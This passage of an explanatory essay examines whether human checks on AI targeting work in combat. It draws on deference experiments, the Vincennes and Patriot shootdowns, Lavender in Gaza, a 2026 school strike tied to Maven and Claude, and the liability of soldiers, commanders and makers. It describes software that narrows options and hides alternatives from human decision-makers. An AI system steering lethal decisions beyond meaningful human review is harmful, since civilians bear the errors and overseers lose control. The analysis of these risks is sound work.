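No participant's choice could kill anyone. Holbrook and colleagues used pictures to convey the stakes, and the West Point cadets earned a little course credit whatever they answered. The Israeli results suggest that people become warier of a machine when more civilians might die. But survey participants risk nothing by refusing a strike, whereas a soldier facing an armed man risks her life, and fear could make her readier to accept an alarm and shoot.

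### What a second check is worth

Suppose a soldier checks each of the detector's alarms in the valley before anyone fires. About 100 of the alarms are for civilians and 9.5 are for fighters. Judging on her own, she would mistake one civilian in ten for a fighter and recognise nine fighters in ten.

If the operator's mistakes are independent of the software's, the two error rates multiply. The software wrongly flags 1 percent of civilians and she wrongly approves 10 percent of those, so together they wrongly target 0.1 percent of civilians. That puts about ten civilians in danger instead of 100. She also rejects one in ten of the real fighters the software flags, which leaves about 8.6 fighters. More than half of the people she approves are still civilians.

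If she approves whatever the software flags, all 100 civilians stay in danger and the check adds nothing except delay. Most people fall somewhere between these two cases. Let f be the software's false-alarm rate, e the soldier's own error rate, and d the share of cases in which she gives up a correct judgement because the software disagrees:

combined false-alarm rate = f × [e + (1 − e) × d]

The table applies this to the valley. The rates at which people deferred come from tasks involving aircraft and remembered symbols, so they show how much deference matters but do not predict what soldiers would do.

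| How often she gives up a correct judgement | Civilians she approves, of about 100 flagged |
|---|---|
| Never | 10 |
| 11%, as estimated for the West Point cadets | 20 |
| 35%, as estimated for the comparable public | 41 |
| 58%, as for Holbrook's students after a disagreement | 62 |
| Always | 100 |

A soldier who defers to the machine in only one case in nine approves shots at twice as many civilians as one who never defers.

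A soldier can also make the same errors as the software without deferring to it. Suppose all 100 flagged civilians are herders with rifles. The rifles that trigger the software also worry the soldier, so she might mistake six in ten armed herders for fighters, even though she misjudges only one civilian in ten overall. She would then approve shooting 60 of the 100.

A second check helps most when the person knows or can see something the software doesn't. DARPA's threat detector raised far fewer false alarms once a soldier viewed its images, because a person easily recognises a bird or a swaying branch. A soldier who sees only a cropped picture of a man with a rifle has no such advantage over software that flags rifles. If she can turn the camera and see his goats, or remembers that herders use the path, she is much less likely to make the same mistake as the software.

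That independence may fade as people get used to a system. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports civilian experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it was gone. A soldier who trained for a year with a display that marked every rifle might come to see a threat wherever the display would mark one.

Even a good check may also not reduce deaths if the software proposes many more targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that generates 50 a day. If the human process is wrong about one target in ten, it makes ten mistakes a year. Software and a careful reviewer who together are wrong about one in 100 would still make about 180, because they would handle more than 18,000 targets. Shereshevsky's own concern is lawful strikes. He argues that armies have often spared lawful targets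 because they lacked the capacity to attack them all, and that such software removes this restraint.

### Rejecting a false alarm under fire

To show that a soldier can veto a false alarm in combat, an experiment would need a machine that sometimes marks a harmless person as a target, researchers who know the correct answer, and a participant who is free to refuse the shot but has a reason to fear waiting. The table compares the experiments on these points.

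| Experiment | Could it show someone rejecting a false alarm? | Pressure on participants |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Yes, but only from memory | Pictures shown briefly; no danger |
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | Yes, for aircraft | Seven or ten seconds to identify the aircraft; no danger |
| *Black Box Warfare* | No; it measured approval of strikes | Hypothetical strikes |
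| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Yes, for people on video | None; many found the clips slow |
| Tossell and colleagues | No; the dilemma had no correct answer | Hypothetical deaths |

People did reject wrong advice in these experiments. Four in ten of Holbrook's students kept their answer when the robot disagreed, and the West Point cadets usually ignored an AI that misidentified an aircraft. None of them did so under fire, or even under simulated fire in a realistic exercise.

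Such a test looks feasible. Researchers could repeat the building-clearing drill that Biggs and colleagues ran with soldiers and Marines, add a helmet display that sometimes marked an unarmed man as a threat, and compare the results with those of a group without the display. They would need more than 24 participants and a display about as accurate as the real one.

### A marker over a man's head

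The soldier on patrol now sees a marker above the man on the hillside. If she has a clear view and time to watch, the Australian and West Point results give some reason to hope she will judge him for herself. If he is half hidden by a rock in poor light, she would most want the display's help, but she will also be less sure of her own judgement. Holbrook's participants deferred to the machine most often when they were unsure.

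In the aircraft and drone tasks, participants gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. But a soldier may see a marker on her helmet display before she notices the man it marks. She then looks at him already knowing that the software has labeled him a threat, and his rifle seems to confirm it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. An army could program the display to mark a person but withhold the word "threat" until the soldier has made her own assessment. That takes time, and she may not want to wait when someone is shooting at her.

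Besides labelling each marker with its cause, the army could train her with false markers, so that she gets used to overruling the display. The training would also have to include correct markers on people she had missed, because many of the Australian trainees stopped trusting the software after one mistake. A soldier who does that may ignore a marker over a man who is about to shoot her.

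## Whether combat leaves time for a human decision

A soldier who has a minute to watch a man marked as a target might realize that he is a herder. Advocates of autonomous weapons answer that soldiers rarely have that long in combat and that delay gets them killed, so people should supervise the weapons and step in when something looks wrong, instead of deciding on each attack.

Defending against missiles and drones often leaves no time for a human decision, because the enemy decides when they arrive. In an attack on people, the attacker usually chooses the moment, so there is usually time for a person to decide. A gunman already aiming at a soldier leaves her only seconds, but she can shoot him without waiting for anyone's approval. A machine might still shoot him sooner than she could, which makes this the hardest case for anyone who wants a human to decide every time.

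### Missiles and swarms

The American Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it needs an operator to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part directly. This concession carries some weight because Hawley, a US Army psychologist, has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and has grown less optimistic about automation in that time.

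Small drones are slower but come in larger numbers. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers its last kilometre in 20 seconds. If an operator needed five seconds to check each one, she could approve shots at only four drones out of a swarm of thirty in that time. Koecke replies that armies set the pace of battle by the weapons they choose, but that doesn't help her once the attack has begun. She could approve fire on the whole swarm at once, but she would then be approving fire on an area of sky, and her decision would be only as good as her knowledge of what else is flying there.

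### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

The USS Vincennes, Arkin's example of people misreading good data, is also relevant to how much time combat leaves for a human decision. The cruiser carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks many aircraft at once, and shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the minutes before the launch from the ship's recordings.

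The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran also used for fighters. An operator picked up a military transponder signal, possibly from a fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. From then on the crew believed an F-14 was approaching, and the aircraft did not answer their warnings. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The captain knew of the threat for about four of those minutes and spent most of that time dealing with the speedboats. Once the aircraft was within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

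In the last half minute or so, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, though his console would have shown it climbing steadily. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same data in front of him but passed on the report without looking. Investigators thought stress and fatigue had led the petty officer to interpret what he saw to match the attack he expected.

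The altitude error supports Arkin's argument. But Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that this was still left to human judgment. An automatic weapon would have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft. American directives in the region labelled every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and a machine that followed such a rule might also have fired at a climbing airliner. Crowe doubted that the altitude error decided the outcome, but the general in charge of Central Command thought the last report that the plane was descending might have been pivotal.

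In *The Fog of War*, the Navy's historian explains the altitude error differently (Cox, 2018). According to Cox, the captain asked about the contact by its track number, but the computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to an American jet descending towards a carrier, so the crew's answer correctly described the jet instead of the airliner. If this account is right, the software's handling of track numbers contributed to an error that people usually blame on panic.

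The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner because it was climbing steadily and he saw no sign of a fighter's radar. He did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis was giving its crew a better picture than his own. Cox also reports that the Vincennes had left its assigned station and crossed into Iranian waters to pursue the boats, and that some officers thought its captain had created his own emergency. The official inquiry found that the Vincennes's captain had acted prudently, and Crowe put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

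The case partly supports both sides. More automation might have corrected the altitude error, but the crew might also have had time to correct the other errors if the ship had kept its distance. Crowe recommended that the main display show whether a contact was climbing or descending, a change that would satisfy either side.

### Patriot in 2003

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, soldiers trusted a computer that was wrong. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed it was aimed at them. The criteria for that classification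 covered missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its soldiers lacked the wider air picture.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired in line with their rules. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. ARI, an American policy group, puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds, which would have left almost no time for a decision. The inquiry's figure is more reliable because the inquiry had access to the witness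 statements. With training in how to use that minute, the crew could probably have avoided the mistake.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by putting the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could track targets but not fire until somebody returned the launchers to ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, its missile struck a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley thinks that the officer either did not know what his order would do or forgot under pressure.

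Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, the threat that justified its speed. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, its batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. Patriot also hit two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of its 11 engagements were against its own side. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights during the campaign, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. As with the valley full of civilians, even a tiny error rate was likely to produce a tragedy.

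The board concluded that a largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions, and it recommended more operator control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing had already urged crews to run the system manually. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that arrangement to work. Iraq fired no more of them, so it is unknown how many would have got through.

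The Patriot record casts doubt on whether people can supervise instead of deciding. A general described the operators' job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at staying alert for a rare event and then quickly understanding a complicated situation. In Hawley's view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. A person who decides on every launch at least has a reason to keep watching the screen.

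### A legal minimum of five seconds

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must act faster. The paper argues that people form almost no picture of a situation in under three seconds and gain little after about seven. One of the studies it cites tested how long drivers need to understand the traffic around an automated car. Drivers only have to see where the other cars are, but the soldier on the hillside has to work out who the man is, and five seconds is enough to see his rifle but probably not to find the wolf.

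ARI accepts that five seconds does not guarantee a real decision. The advantage of a fixed number is that an inspector could check it in a computer log. Legal scholars have mostly preferred standards without a number. JURIST's commentary lists some, from "sufficient time for deliberation" to a power to intervene "at any point in time". These fit more situations but are harder to check, and an army could claim to have met the first after almost any delay.

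### Drones that lose their link

Jamming creates a different problem from speed. In Ukraine, both sides jam radio signals so heavily that the pilot of a small attack drone often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres before the target. Ukrainian and Russian engineers have therefore added terminal guidance, which lets the pilot mark a vehicle on the screen so that the software locks on to its image and keeps the drone flying at it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

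The American directive treats the drone as semi-autonomous because the pilot has chosen the target. But nobody can stop it once the link is gone. If a man the pilot has marked then raises his hands to surrender, the drone will still hit him. The time without human control lasts only seconds when the pilot marks the target from a few hundred metres, but it grows as engineers extend the range at which the drone can lock on.

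In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. That claim comes from Russia's enemy, and outsiders can't tell how often the V2U has picked a target in combat without a pilot. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, said that in his experience automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

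There are also ways to counter jamming without autonomy. Both armies fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which no radio signal can jam, so the pilot sees the target until impact. The cable limits range, adds weight and can snag, but it shows that a broken radio link does not always force an army to give up human control. When it does, ARI points out, an autonomous weapon is most useful in the same conditions in which nobody can correct its mistakes.

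### Target lists in Gaza

Reports about Lavender, the Israeli target-listing system, began in April 2024 with an investigation by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the program rated how likely Gaza's residents were to belong to armed groups and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. They said that the twenty-second checks often confirmed only that the target was a man, although the army knew that roughly one in ten of those marked was a mistake.

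The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts had to check independently whether each target met the legal conditions. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they have neither the software nor a record of how long officers spent on each name.

If the officers' account is right, nothing about the targets required such haste. They told Abraham that the army often struck the men at home, at night. A man asleep at home is not an immediate threat. An army may have only a short time to hit him once it has found him, but it can check who he is beforehand. Twenty seconds each for 37,000 people is about 206 hours of work for one officer. Spending an hour on each would have taken a hundred officers a little over nine working weeks, which is a lot of work but not the kind of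 time pressure a soldier faces under fire.

### The first day of the Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. After a month the total had reached 13,000, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and recommends targets. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that work on target lists that used to take staff hours now took several minutes (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that humans kept the final authority over what to strike and when (*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, The New Indian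 Express).

Planners had a military reason to hurry, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The next day an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. A faster decision to fire would not have helped those soldiers, because they didn't know that anything was coming. According to the Army's inquiry, described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), radar never detected the drone, no alarm sounded, and the soldiers had left their bunkers after an all-clear about 20 minutes earlier.

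The campaign itself can also create a need for speed. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official says that about two weeks into any war, commanders run out of prepared targets and start demanding new ones. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders confused the pace of strikes with progress towards victory.

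### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and American records still listed it as a military site.

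The building had looked like a school for years. Satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An American analyst noted changes as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site's old classification went into Maven with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day.

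Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry blamed several failures. The order for an overwhelming first day had left less time to finalise targets. Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is not clear why. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, leaving one of the ten people at the command that ran the attack, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. These accounts come from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November.

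Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault and that it is not responsible for the underlying data. Former military officials blamed the people who had fed Maven outdated records. Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge, thought the strike almost certainly used coordinates that somebody had supplied. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to help rank targets, but no published evidence shows that AI chose the school by itself.

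The case is therefore poor evidence about autonomous weapons but better evidence about speed. The target was a fixed building that had been a school for most of a decade, so the Pentagon had years to check it. The time between the order and the attack was short, but the American government controlled it. Software that compared recent satellite images with the file on every target might have detected the football pitch. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies.

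### Choices that never reach the commander

Measuring how long an officer looks at a target assumes that she sees the right options. Talbert (2026), an Army reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* that AI may already have removed them. Talbert imagines a commander facing a screen full of buildings and heat signatures, with aircraft overhead that have only a few minutes of fuel left. The software highlights one building. The commander may think carefully about whether to strike it, but she never learns which other buildings the software considered, or that one reading of the evidence suggested this one was harmless.

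Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, in which the person at least sees the alternatives. The experiments on deference would not detect a triage trap, because their participants all saw the object they were judging. Talbert says the Patriot shootdowns were not triage traps either, since the crews had contrary evidence in front of them. The argument rests on reasoning and on reports such as those about Lavender, and Talbert gives no measurements of how often the trap occurs.

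Commanders have long chosen from options that their staff had already narrowed. Good staff officers leave out most of what they know, because a commander could not review everything and still make decisions. But a commander can ask an officer what she left out and why, and she may remember a doubt that she didn't write down. With software, the commander can learn what was left out and why only if the designers made it keep the rejected options.

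Talbert would therefore require targeting software to show competing explanations, alternative targets and its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. Under Talbert's rules, the person who finds a target could not also approve the attack. The screen would hide the software's confidence score until the analyst had recorded a judgement, and questioning a target would take no more clicks than approving it. Before a strike, whoever authorised it would give the reason in one sentence. Talbert exempts missile defence and swarms, where a delay of seconds can be fatal, and expects that in other settings soldiers under pressure will find ways around the rules.

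These safeguards might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. Several stages of review already separated the people who listed the site from those who launched the missiles. An officer could have given a one-sentence reason for the strike, that the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, and believed it. A duty to show competing explanations would have been the most likely to save the school, but only if Maven had had access to the note that the analyst left in another system in 2019.

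## When a mistaken shot is unlawful and who answers for it

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. An officer who knowingly aimed missiles at a school full of children would commit one, but an officer who fired on the school because an outdated record listed it as a naval site, as American records did in Minab, may not have. Neither a civilian's death nor a false positive on a soldier's display is therefore enough to prove a war crime.

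Suppose a farmer walks home at dusk with a spade over his shoulder. A soldier is watching the path from behind a wall 200 metres away, and nobody is shooting at her. The software in her helmet display marks the farmer as a threat. She looks at him for two seconds, mistakes the spade for a rifle and kills him.

### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally punishes war crimes only if the accused acted with "intent and knowledge" (Article 30). A mistake of fact is a defence if it removes that mental element (Article 32). The soldier meant to kill the man but did not know he was a civilian. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, conclude that such an honest mistake is a defence at the ICC even if it was unreasonable. Judges would find an absurd mistake harder to believe, but if they believed the soldier,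 they would have to acquit her.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a wider standard. When it tried the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić for the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo, it held that reckless attacks on civilians were also war crimes. A soldier is reckless if he realises that his target may well be a civilian and fires anyway. The tribunal did not treat carelessness, where the soldier never considers that possibility, as enough.

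The drafters of the Rome Statute considered recklessness and left it out. Hathaway and Khan argue that this suits a court that handles only the gravest crimes, and that national courts can still punish reckless killings under customary law. Others doubt that customary law goes so far. The legal scholar Brian Cox questions the recklessness standard in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) and treats the tribunals' judgments as only a subsidiary source of custom. The legal scholar Jens Ohlin fears that if intent included recklessness, every commander who knew that a lawful attack would kill some bystanders would be guilty of attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan answer that harm to bystanders is a separate issue.

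Under the wider standard, the soldier's guilt depends on what she knew about the display. If her instructors had told her that most markers in the district marked civilians, and she fired on the marker alone, she accepted the risk of killing a civilian. If they had told her only that engineers had tested the software extensively, she was careless at most. Soldiers are therefore harder to convict when their army doesn't tell them the error rates.

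The defence also depends on who is firing. In 2014, a missile launched from territory held by pro-Russian separatists shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder, although it thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. It found that they had still intended to destroy an aircraft and kill the people in it. The three men had no combatant immunity, which protects members of a state's armed forces from prosecution for lawful acts of war. If a member of an armed group had worn the helmet and shot the farmer, a court could convict him of ordinary murder even if he had honestly mistaken the spade for a rifle.

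### What it takes to verify a target

A soldier who has committed no crime may still have broken the duty of precaution, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) divides this duty into four steps. The attacker gathers information about the target, judges how reliable it is, decides whether the law allows an attack, and confirms that the person in her sights is the one she checked. Because the law requires effort rather than success, an attacker who does all this properly and still kills a civilian has complied.

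The soldier did badly on the second step because she trusted the marker and took her own glance as confirmation. She had cover and time to watch the man through her rifle sight until the blade of the spade showed. She therefore probably breached the duty, though a soldier under accurate fire might not have.

Article 57 imposes a duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the article in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry out this duty. Sari considers this view outdated. The British military manual applies the duty even to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, if they have some discretion over the attack.

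National military manuals differ on how certain an attacker must be that a person is a lawful target. Under Norway's manual, this must be more likely than not, while the French and Spanish manuals require reasonable certainty. The United Kingdom gives the person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, and the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks no fixed threshold can be right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

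A marker alone could not satisfy even the Norwegian test in the valley where 91 percent of alarms pointed at civilians. Where half the people were fighters, the same marker would be right about 99 times in 100 and could satisfy any of these tests. A soldier can't apply the test unless somebody has told her which kind of place she is in.

It is harder to say who must verify the target when a drone picks the farmer and attacks him by itself. The ICRC wants whoever activates the drone to make every legal assessment beforehand. Sari objects that the duty concerns the particular person attacked, and at launch the drone has not yet picked anyone. If humans had to perform the whole duty themselves, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe. Sari concludes that a machine may do some or even all of the verification if it can meet the required standard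 and if human checking would destroy the military advantage. If a person could feasibly check more reliably, she has to be involved.

Sari compares the Israeli Harpy with weapons that recognise targets by learned features of their appearance. The Harpy circles over an area and dives on enemy radars, which it recognises by their emissions. An active enemy air-defence radar is a military target, so the feature the Harpy detects is nearly the same as the legal category. Learned features of appearance are a proxy for the legal category and may fit it poorly. A drone that looks for men carrying long objects would be an extreme case.

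Sari's reading fits the wording of Article 57 well, but it is hard to apply in practice. A drone can carry out checks but has no legal duty to breach, so if it mistakes the spade for a rifle, a lawyer has to ask whether its commander had good enough reason to trust those checks. The answer again depends on the drone's error rate among people like the farmer. Proportionality raises a similar problem, because nobody can weigh the danger to bystanders until the drone has found its target. Sari notes that referring the decision to a person would slow the drone down, that current AI is not good enough to make the decision itself, and that breaking off whenever civilians are near would severely limit the drone's usefulness.

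### Gibraltar, 1988

The test is stricter if the soldier is doing police work, and courts have been more willing to examine the decisions that led to the shot. In March 1988, soldiers of the SAS, a British special forces regiment, shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. Officers had told the soldiers that the three had left a car bomb in the town and could set it off with a hidden remote control. None of the three was armed or had a detonator, and their parked car contained no bomb, though police later found explosives in another car in Spain.

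The families took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which decided *McCann v United Kingdom* in 1995. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, officials may use no more force than is "absolutely necessary". The court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot to prevent an explosion, and found that their actions did not themselves violate the right to life. But it held, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated that right because the authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar, had made too little allowance for errors in their intelligence, and had passed guesses to the soldiers as certainties. The soldiers' training, which taught them to keep firing until a suspect was dead, made these failures worse.

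A display that shows the word "threat" when the software has only calculated a probability presents a guess as a certainty. If the farmer had died at a checkpoint in Europe, his family could argue that the state was at fault for the label, the threshold and the soldier's training, even if the soldier was not at fault. Even if the farmer had been carrying a rifle, the marker would not have justified the shot unless he had been about to use the rifle on someone. In war, Article 57 also covers the people who planned the attack, but a victim's family seldom finds a court that will examine the planners' decisions.

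### The commander, the reviewer and the maker

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a soldier's commander is liable if he knew, or should have known, that his troops were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, but it applies only if the troops committed a crime, and a soldier's honest mistake is not a crime.

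The commander could also be liable for his own orders. The Yugoslav tribunal held that an officer is responsible if he gives an order aware of a substantial likelihood that somebody will commit a crime in carrying it out. If patrols had reported for weeks that the display was marking farmers, and the commander still ordered his soldiers to shoot at every marker, he would have been reckless, whatever they believed. The commander who never asked about errors would be harder to convict, although he probably breached the duty of precaution.

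The reviewer who approved the display played a less direct part in the shot. Article 36 puts the duty to review new weapons on the state, and no treaty makes a poor review a crime. To convict the reviewer of a war crime, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that somebody else committed one and that the reviewer knowingly helped. If he had hidden test results, his own country could discipline or prosecute him. There may be no reviewer, because a government can argue that a display is not a weapon and so needs no review.

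The ICC tries only individuals, so it could not try the company that made the display. After the Second World War, a British military court convicted two men whose firm had supplied Zyklon B to concentration camps, because they knew the SS was using it to kill people there. An engineer who expects soldiers to use a display against fighters does not have comparable knowledge of a crime.

Families can sue a company for damages without proving a crime, as the students in Baltimore County have sued Omnilert. A suit over a death in war is much less likely to succeed. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system. A US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because American law bars claims arising from combat. American contractors can also defend themselves by showing that the government approved the design and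 that they disclosed the dangers they knew of.

### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I it must pay compensation for violations of humanitarian law if the case demands it. Nobody has to prove that an official had a guilty mind. But if the soldier, her commander and the planners all took every feasible precaution, the state could argue that there was no violation.

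A state could be at fault even when no individual is. Hathaway and Khan studied the American military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found that mistakes were often the predictable result of a system in which the military learned too little from earlier ones. They doubt that prosecuting more individuals would reduce such errors, and would put more weight on the state's duty to correct the system. For the display, that duty would mean recording every false marker, finding out what caused it, and changing the software or the instructions.

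Governments often pay without accepting responsibility. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died on Flight 655, without admitting liability. After an American drone killed ten civilians, including seven children, in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon called the attack a tragic mistake and punished nobody. When an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because none of them had known they were attacking a hospital.

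Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, argues that if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, no one is criminally liable for what an autonomous weapon does, even if the result looks like a war crime. She proposes that the state pay for serious violations, much as a company pays for an industrial accident. A victim's family would then not need to find a guilty person. Governments would first have to accept such a system, and a rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of fighting.

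### A gun that fires before she decides

Now suppose that the soldier's first brain response to the spade fires the gun, as in Koecke's Mode B, and kills the farmer before she is aware of seeing him. White (2008) argued in *Brave New World* that prosecutors might be unable to prove that a person in her position had acted voluntarily, which criminal law in most countries requires.

White relied on experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet. In 1983 Libet asked volunteers to flex a wrist whenever they liked, and to note the position of a fast-moving dot when they first felt the intention to move. Brain activity leading to the movement began about 550 milliseconds before it, but the volunteers became aware of their decision only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet thought this still left a person about 100 milliseconds to veto the movement. People dispute what the experiment shows about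 free will, but White's legal argument requires only that the gun fires before the soldier can stop it.

Her guilt might then depend on why the law requires an act. Courts may have insisted on something visible because nobody could prove what a person was thinking, in which case the computer's record of her brain activity might replace the missing act. Or the reason may be that it would be unfair to punish a person for a thought she never chose to act on, and then no record would be enough. White points out that the drafters of the Rome Statute left out a definition of the criminal act because they couldn't agree on how to treat omissions. Article 30 is a further obstacle because the soldier had formed no intention to kill the farmer when the gun fired.

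Unlike Koecke, White thought such weapons would probably be lawful if accurate, and so feared that states would develop them partly because their users could escape punishment. A state could avoid the problem by giving soldiers time to review each shot, but Noll (2014) argues in *Weaponising Neurotechnology* that a review thorough enough to satisfy the law would remove the weapon's speed advantage.

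The usual reply is that a court can judge an earlier decision. In 1956 New York's highest court let prosecutors proceed against Emil Decina, an epileptic driver who had killed four children during a seizure. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he had chosen to drive alone knowing he might have one. By the same reasoning, if a soldier switches on the gun in a crowded market, knowing that it fires at anything resembling a rifle, a court could judge that decision.

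This reply works well for recklessness but less well under the Rome Statute. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A soldier who knows that the gun sometimes makes mistakes does not know that it will kill a civilian today. But suppose a commander has a test report predicting that a weapon will shoot about ten civilians for every fighter, and he sends it into the valley. He can't say which civilians will die, but a prosecutor could argue that he knew some would. Thorough testing would make it harder for him to plead ignorance. A commander whose tests predicted one wrong shot in a thousand would almost certainly not be guilty.

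Cases of electrical muscle stimulation are easier to classify. A soldier intended the shot if she had already decided to shoot and the current only bent her finger sooner. If the current bent her finger before she had decided, the movement was not a voluntary act, regardless of what she remembers.

White also wanted to extend command responsibility to people who approve a weapon that creates an unreasonable risk of war crimes, including its designers. This would cover the people who know most about a weapon's errors. It would also make people war criminals for bad judgement, and White accepts that the law should not label them unfairly. Governments may not want to prosecute their best engineers. White notes that the United States shielded the rocket designer Wernher von Braun after 1945, while a court tried others over the slave labour used to build his rockets.

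### Nobody to blame, or the nearest person

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that keep learning while in use create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If its behaviour changes in ways that neither could foresee, it would be unfair to blame either of them, which leaves nobody to hold responsible.

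Robert Sparrow applied this idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon makes mistakes, and the commander did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody who can fairly answer for each death, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

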